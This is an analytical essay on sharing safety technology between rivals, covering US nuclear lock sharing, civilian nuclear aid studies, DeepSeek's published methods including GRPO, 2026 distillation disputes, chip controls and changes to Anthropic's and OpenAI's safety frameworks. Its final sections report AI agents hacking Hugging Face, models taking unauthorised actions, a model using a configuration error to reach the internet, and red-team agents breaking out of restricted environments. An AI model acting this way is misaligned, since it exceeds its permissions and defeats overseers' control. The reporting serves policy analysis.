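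The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this decision and three later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), using historical documents and interviews to work out why officials helped or refused. The table summarises the four cases.

| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of the locks and the reasons for them | Designs |
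| Russia, 1990s | Protective containers, safer railcars, equipment for guarding storage sites, and talks between warhead scientists | Secret details of warheads |
| China, 1990s | Talks between laboratories on guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Locks |
| Pakistan, 2000s | Training and equipment for guarding weapons and material | Locks |

In Ding's explanation, a country can pass on a simple safety device by describing the idea, as McNaughton did, but a complex device also requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that experts can't fully write down and have to teach in person. That takes long contact between the two countries' scientists, who must trust each other enough to talk usefully without giving away secrets. American and Russian weapons laboratories built up such contact quickly after 1991. American and Chinese laboratories had less of it and lost most of what they had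 in 1999, when a U.S. House committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

The explanation is plausible, but four cases can't rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and full of badly guarded nuclear material, so the American government had unusually strong reasons to help, regardless of what the scientists thought of each other. Trust between scientists also tends to rise and fall with trust between governments, and the events of 1999 suggest that when the two differ, trust between governments matters more.

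China offers a cleaner comparison, because the recipient stays the same and only the technology changes. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety that was eager to learn. The United States refused it locks but helped it guard nuclear material, and the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, recount how, between 2014 and 2020, a Stanford centre also worked with Chinese experts on protection against nuclear terrorism. Officials probably gave this kind of help because guards, fences and inventories have nothing to do with how a warhead works. Distrust of China can't explain why they gave it but refused locks, since the distrust would apply to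 both.

Even this help depends on politics. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, says strategic competition has derailed official cooperation at the centre, although unofficial experts from both countries met there in July 2026.

### What officials feared

The most direct fear was that a lock would reveal the design of the weapon around it. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that this fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing locks with China in the early 1990s, and that some officials raised it again about Pakistan after 2001. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos and an early supporter of the locks, told them that any country that acquires nuclear weapons should get this help because preventing unauthorised use matters most.

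Both positions are right about some locks. Fully explaining a lock that is part of the warhead requires explaining some of the warhead. Sharing an early lock, or just the idea of one, reveals much less, and sharing an armoured container reveals almost nothing. No public evidence shows that this kind of safety help gave a rival a weapon design, but that is weak evidence for sharing more, because American officials withheld the details most likely to reveal one.

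Officials also worried that locks would make a rival confident enough to deploy more weapons. A government that fears losing control of its warheads may keep them in storage, perhaps in pieces, and a reliable lock removes that reason for restraint. The American experience gives this worry some support. Kennedy's order covered both the weapons already in Europe and those the United States had yet to send, so locks accompanied further deployment.

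Supporters of sharing reply that a government that feels threatened will deploy its weapons anyway, so it is better for those weapons to have locks. China and Pakistan have both more than doubled their arsenals since the United States refused to share locks with them, so refusal was not enough to prevent growth. It is impossible to know whether the arsenals would have grown faster with locks. Pakistani officials have since said that their country developed its own codes. If so, the refusal may have delayed the safety benefit without preventing any deployment.

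The third objection, that help rewards a country for building the bomb, came up mainly over Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and they promise not to help any other country make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998 and has never joined the treaty. According to Sanger and Broad, the Bush administration concluded that it could not legally share the locks. It had still spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, including on training, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

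A government is unlikely to pay for a nuclear weapons programme just to be given locks. Recognition is a stronger incentive, but the United States gave far more of it to India than to Pakistan when it opened civilian nuclear trade with India in 2008, although neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If rewards encourage other countries to build weapons, that agreement is much more likely to have done so than the training of Pakistani guards.

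The recipient can also have fears. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. They had no such reason to distrust an idea that their own engineers could turn into a device, so sharing only the idea would have reduced both sides' worries.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

Civilian nuclear technology is harder to separate from weapons. Reactor fuel usually needs *enrichment*, which raises the share of the kind of uranium that splits easily, and the same machines can enrich uranium further until it is suitable for a bomb. A reprocessing plant can also extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

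In December 1953, President Eisenhower moved the United States away from the strict nuclear secrecy it had adopted in 1946. He proposed at the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of atomic energy, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States and other suppliers trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spread civilian technology and check that countries did not use it for weapons.

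The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA inspections. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed countries could soon rise steeply, but *The IAEA Solution* counts about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have. It argues that civilian help was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option.

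It is difficult to establish that sharing civilian nuclear technology kept countries from building weapons, because allied protection, cost and outside pressure discouraged them at the same time. Ukraine, for example, also received security assurances and money when it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Sharing also helped India explode its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

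### Does civilian help spread weapons?

India's case alone cannot show whether civilian help usually makes weapons more likely. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this with data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

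In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that countries supplying civilian nuclear technology mostly helped allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little, so suppliers were not choosing recipients for their restraint. Political friendship is a poor guide to what a recipient will do twenty years later. Among the cases listed in the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's later book is American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, which ended with the revolution that made Iran an enemy.

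Four scholars replied to Fuhrmann's finding in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's own research had linked the spread of weapons to a much narrower kind of help: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If he is right, a supplier can avoid much of the danger by withholding a few technologies.

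*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is the most detailed challenge. Miller examined whether countries with nuclear power reactors were more likely to start seeking weapons, using one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. The table's numbers of programmes started are calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation that year | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Annual chance |
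|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

In the bottom two rows, the chance of starting a weapons programme is about two and a half times as high for countries with a reactor operating or on the way, which seems to support Fuhrmann. But the difference rests on four programmes, including Iran's, which began while the war with Iraq had stopped work on its reactor. Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, which itself makes a weapons programme easier. Once Miller controlled for wealth and industry, a country with a reactor had 40% higher odds of starting a programme in a given year, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Basic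 industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

Power reactors also made little visible difference to whether countries succeeded in getting nuclear weapons. Of the countries that sought weapons from 1954 onwards, four of the nine with an energy programme obtained them (44%), compared with three of the eight without one (38%). The sample is so small that counting North Korea as having an energy programme would widen the gap to 50% against about 29%.

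Miller argues that power reactors make a country easier to watch and punish. Foreign contractors and inspectors visit its sites, and most reactors depend on fuel from a small group of suppliers, who can stop selling it. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. A government that wants a bomb may prefer to do without power reactors and keep its whole programme secret. Iraq did this in the 1980s, and the CIA missed the programme partly because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor first.

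The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, while Miller counted power reactors and left out research reactors, the type that gave India its plutonium. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. They may have gained trained scientists without the foreign fuel and inspections that Miller thinks hold countries back. Governments already interested in weapons may also have asked for more civilian help, which would make the agreements partly a result of that interest.

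On balance, the evidence supports moderate worry about spreading nuclear skills and stronger worry about spreading enrichment and reprocessing. It gives little reason to worry about a power reactor that runs on imported fuel under inspection. That last finding doesn't apply to published research, because nobody can withdraw a paper's contents from its readers the way a supplier can stop selling fuel.

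### Separating safety from capability

Safety help can be both more valuable and more dangerous when the country receiving it is less trusted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an unauthorised nuclear explosion is 0.1% a year in a trusted country and 1% in a distrusted one. A lock that halves the chance prevents 0.05 percentage points of annual risk in the first country and 0.5 in the second, ten times as much. Suppose also that any weapons knowledge that leaks with the lock is ten times as harmful in the second country. Sharing the lock then does ten times as much net good there, or ten times as much net harm, depending on how much weapons knowledge leaks.

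In practice the two factors differ, because distrust of a government's intentions is separate from distrust of its control over its weapons. The Soviet Union of the 1960s was hostile but controlled its warheads tightly, so it probably had less to gain from locks than its hostility suggested. Pakistan after 2001 was officially an American partner, but many American experts thought its arsenal was among the most exposed to theft by terrorists. Of the recipients, Pakistan's control over its weapons worried them most, so by that measure it also had the most to gain from locks. The United States gave Pakistan's government training and guards instead, because it could provide those without sharing knowledge about warheads.

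RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It accepts that the United States may, for its own sake, want to keep its competitors safer, but warns that help with safety could also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on things like risk management and incident reporting. This would avoid transferring most capabilities, but it may be too cautious as a general rule. The containers and railcars that the United States gave Russia were also technical help, and they protected warheads without improving them.

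## DeepSeek's papers and the exchange between American and Chinese laboratories

American officials could decide which nuclear safety devices China received, but nobody makes that decision for most AI research, because companies and universities in both countries publish it and read each other's papers. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models, credited the Western research behind its 2024 and 2025 models, and researchers elsewhere quickly took up some of its own methods.

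### What DeepSeek used and what it added

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a small model for mathematics. DeepSeek then published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about a large general-purpose model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about training V3 to reason at length before it answers.

| Model | Published work that DeepSeek used | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
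| DeepSeekMath | PPO, a training method from OpenAI; Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; fastText, a text classifier from Facebook | GRPO, a cheaper training method; a procedure for finding mathematical web pages |
| V3 | Google's transformer and mixture-of-experts designs; multi-token prediction, from Meta | A form of attention that needs less memory; a new way to balance work between experts; very large-scale training with 8-bit numbers |
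| R1 | Google's work on step-by-step reasoning; reinforcement learning from human feedback | A demonstration that a model can learn to reason from automatically checked answers |

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the model wastes computing time. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the scores used to choose experts, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for idle ones. DeepSeek was still publishing its designs eighteen months after V3, when *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described a model that uses the same method.

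DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming that its chips rent for $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and of experiments with designs and data. Published papers reduce these omitted costs much more than the cost of the final training run, because readers can skip some of the experiments that failed.

One of the borrowed methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came from safety research. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used a version in which V3, rather than people, compared pairs of answers for helpfulness. It also trained a second scoring model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The same research therefore helped a follower make its model both more useful and less harmful, and counting only the uplift would leave out the reduction in harm.

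### How group relative policy optimisation works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The credit an answer receives depends on how its score compares with the model's usual score on that question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the usual score with a *value model*, a second network that predicts the score while the answer is still incomplete. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, because usually only the finished answer receives a score.

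Shao and colleagues dropped the value model and compared several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A fixed rule or a trained scoring model gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
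4. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely, and the tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the first and last are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
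|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | No useful comparison |

Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when the model usually gets the question wrong. If all the answers in a question's group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. A later variant called DAPO discards such groups.

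Two limits stop a single update from changing the model too much. For each token, the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio past a set limit. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a good token's probability from 10% to 12% counts in full, but raising it further adds no reward. The second limit is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The ratio limit comes from PPO, and Shao and colleagues took their formula for the drift penalty from a 2020 note by John Schulman, PPO's first author.

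DeepSeekMath generated 64 answers to each question during this training, and its score on a set of competition problems rose modestly, from 46.8% to 51.7%. A year later, R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, improved much more, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known mathematics competition. DeepSeek gave it no examples of human reasoning and used a program to check whether its mathematical answers were right and whether its code passed tests. DeepSeek avoided trained scoring models for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them. GRPO alone can't explain the difference between the two results, since R1-Zero started from a much larger model and trained for longer.

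The idea of comparing answers within a group would probably have spread without DeepSeek. In February 2024, the month DeepSeekMath appeared, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere published a similar method that compares each answer with the average of the others. DeepSeek may have contributed more by showing openly that simple rewards were enough at this scale.

### Who adopted it

In the autumn of 2025, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributed GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites at least six papers that modify or re-examine GRPO. American developers adopted the method too. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, switched from PPO to GRPO for its Tülu 3.1 model in February 2025. Microsoft used it that spring for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and NVIDIA used it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

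All three developers release weights and describe their training. As with H3, outsiders can't tell how much the leading closed developers benefited. OpenAI already had a working method of its own, because it released its first reasoning model four months before R1. The clearest American beneficiaries of GRPO were therefore universities, nonprofits and companies that weren't at the frontier.

### Measuring the exchange

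Joint papers are a small part of the exchange. The magazine Wired examined more than 5,000 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that about 3% had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. Researchers more often used the other country's models. More than 100 papers with Chinese authors used Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and about 60 with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. Wired counted the papers with an AI tool, so the figures are approximate.

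Most leading Chinese AI researchers who move to the United States seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, followed 100 who were working there in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. DeepSeek relied less on people returning from abroad than on people trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers. More than half had only ever studied and worked in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Several of the main contributors to DeepSeekMath were interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Restricting visas would have done little to stop a team like that from developing GRPO, since its members could learn PPO, the method GRPO modifies, from a paper.

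American products also rely on Chinese weights. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It did so only after users noticed, which suggests that counting only announced cases would understate how many American products use Chinese weights.

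These figures show how much research passes between the two countries and that it goes both ways. They count a paper that cites PPO in passing the same as one that couldn't exist without it, so they can't show how much the research is worth or which country gains more capability from it.

### Papers, weights and distillation

Arguments about helping China often treat three channels as one, although closing any of them would leave the others open.

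| Channel | What the recipient gets | Whether the developer can stop it later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas that still need engineers, data and chips | No |
| Weights | A finished model to run and modify, usually without its training data | No |
| Distillation | Particular skills, copied from a model's answers | Partly, by blocking accounts or hiding the model's reasoning |

Distillation does not require published research. A company can copy a model's programming skill by training on its answers, without learning how the developer produced that skill. Withholding a safety paper would not prevent this, so the scale of distillation is a poor reason for secrecy about research, though it may be a good reason to monitor customer accounts.

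Distillation is also common and often legitimate. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models on R1's answers and released them. Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 report that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of V3's training.

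### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of creating about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

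According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic later told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun sharing information about unauthorised copying through the Frontier Model Forum.

The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi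 K3*. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The public evidence about K3 is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. But a model can also pick up that habit from web pages that contain Claude's answers. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation and to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

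Both sides could be partly right. Fable 5 came out in June, only weeks before K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers late in training but not to build the base model. Anthropic's February accusations rest on stronger evidence, including payment patterns and account data that matched particular employees. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't examine its records.

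Attempts to stop distillation provide some of the best evidence that it matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If that is true, Z.ai had been gaining something from other companies' models. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that November, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

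### Restrictions on chips and secrets

The main American restrictions apply to chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power through data centres abroad. Operators that already provide it may need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards against distillation would affect updates to existing models first, and that the rule would have a major effect later, on training the next flagship models.

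Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases yearly. The rule could therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as good as before. Hardly any single paper could shorten the lag by that much.

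Neither the American nor the Chinese government has made published research its main target. American export rules generally exempt public information. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the plan that May. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of secrets about Google's AI. A week later China proposed rules that would let it ban foreign companies from investing or trading in China if they steal Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). These measures protect what companies choose to keep secret and don't stop them from publishing their own work.

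### Should uplift to Chinese developers count as worse?

Anthropic argues that developers who copy American models are unlikely to copy their safeguards, so dangerous skills could spread without protection, especially if the developers release the weights. This is plausible, because someone who collects Claude's answers to programming questions learns little from them about when to refuse. But DeepSeek's report on R1 describes the company's own safety training. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and admitted that users could undo the protections by training the public model further. This weakness comes from releasing the weights, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has it too.

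The accused companies also differ from one another, with MiniMax making almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek by Anthropic's count. These numbers measure alleged rule-breaking, which is different from caution about dangerous systems, but they show how much a single weight for "Chinese developers" would hide. An assessor of caution should look at each company's tests, safeguards and past decisions, and shouldn't substitute nationality where that evidence is missing.

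The legal argument is stronger, though it concerns the Chinese government's power rather than the risk of accidents by careless developers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and Anthropic warns that Chinese laboratories could pass copied skills to military and surveillance agencies. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the United States has designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company" and that Alibaba is challenging the label as baseless. Someone who fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI has a reason to give extra weight to uplift that reaches it, even if every Chinese company tests its models thoroughly.

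Rivalry can justify different weights for equally careful developers. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, capped at 1, so uplift that can be harmless when it goes to a friendly follower can do harm when it goes to a hostile one.

Enmity is hard to estimate. A start-up in Beijing that wants American customers may care less about who wins than its government does, and two American companies run by people who distrust each other may care a great deal. Restrictions can also increase enmity. If a chip rule widened the lead from 0.60 to 0.66 but raised enmity from 0.9 to 1, it would not improve the leader's safety level, which would stay at about 0.66. In the later model by Stafford and colleagues, helping a very hostile follower can lower the risk if the follower draws level with the leader. Geopolitical rivalry is therefore a reason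 to estimate enmity separately, but it doesn't justify a fixed penalty for every Chinese recipient.

### What closing the channel would cost

American researchers can't easily publish a paper and withhold it from China alone. If they share it only with a restricted group or keep it secret, they also exclude most American universities. China could respond by restricting what its companies publish, or the companies could restrict it themselves, as American companies already have.

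Among DeepSeek's readers, the leading American laboratories would probably lose the least if it stopped publishing. They have their own reasoning methods and enough computing power to test many ideas, while a university group might have no other detailed account of how to train a large reasoning model. This weakens the claim that the leaders learn enough from Chinese papers to make up for what their own papers give away. The exchange would protect their lead only if they gained as much time as their followers. If an American paper saves a Chinese follower a month and a Chinese paper saves the American leader a week, the lead shrinks by about three weeks.

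Safety researchers could lose more if Chinese releases ended, because DeepSeek released R1's weights and made its written reasoning visible. In 2025, for example, Anthropic tested R1 alongside Claude to see whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. Including another developer's model made it easier to tell whether leaving out those influences was peculiar to Claude. Researchers could keep using the weights they already have, but those models would gradually become less representative of the systems people use.

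For a given safety paper, these drawbacks may matter less than what the paper contains. Withholding a detailed method for improving reasoning could plausibly slow a developer that is behind, though Cohere's very similar method to GRPO suggests the delay might be short. Withholding a test for dangerous behaviour would do little to limit Chinese developers' capabilities and would deprive them of a tool for making their models safer.

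## Safety commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI as competitors came closer

The 2013 race model predicts that a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI is a rough test of that prediction. Each publishes a *safety framework*, a set of rules about which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability, and each has changed its rules to take account of competitors. But both also held back some of their work in 2026, when neither had a dependable lead.

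### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined dangerous levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

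If a model had reached a dangerous level in March and its safeguards would not be ready until June, the old rule would have required Anthropic to wait until June, regardless of what its rivals released in the meantime.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now promises a delay only if it has a significant lead. In that case it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has that lead.

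By one measure, that condition was not met on the day the policy took effect, because Anthropic did not top Epoch AI's index for more than a year before June 2026. Anthropic judges its own lead and may use other measures.

People disagree about how large a change this was. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for it pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Critics replied that most readers had understood the promise as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one from the start. Both points seem fair. In practice, Anthropic previously had to revise the policy in public before going ahead without the safeguards, whereas now it only has to conclude that its lead is too small.

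### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. One was that its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had come out by the time the trials finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but it found this uncertainty a poor basis for persuading other companies and governments to act.

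Anthropic also cited slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and pointed to a RAND report on protecting model weights. The report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and probably dependent on help from national security agencies.

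Only this last reason directly supports weakening the pause. If nobody can build the required safeguards, an unconditional promise could stop the company for years. But a company without rivals could wait, so the argument depends on competition even though Anthropic didn't list it as a separate reason. Anthropic was more explicit about competition that June. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by a single laboratory would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation the situation requires. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop together, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

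Version 3.0 also added some obligations. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. A nonbinding goal can therefore produce real work, though this one didn't require Anthropic to delay a model.

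### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI revised its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment:

1. It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
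3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than its rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but there is a sensible argument for it. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help with one. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's poorly controlled system doesn't make OpenAI's own system any less likely to escape control, and a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger.

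The conditions make the clause narrower than its critics feared, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. Several small adjustments could each pass the third condition and still add up to a large one. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment publicly and doesn't seem to have announced one, so it has probably not used the clause.

OpenAI is changing the framework again. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. The changes it described were stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, one of the few public figures for what a developer gives up for safety. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used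 the existing framework to classify Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. It doesn't appear to have published the finished rewrite, so it is unclear whether it will keep the clause about rivals.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some work in which its models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it also paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI ordered the second pause because preliminary tests had left it unable to rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were at the Critical level.

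OpenAI then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

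Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to incidents, reported in late July, in which Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios stressed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether.

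In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek international coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Meta, which was not in the lead, said that month that it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

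OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the weaknesses and restarted on 1 October.

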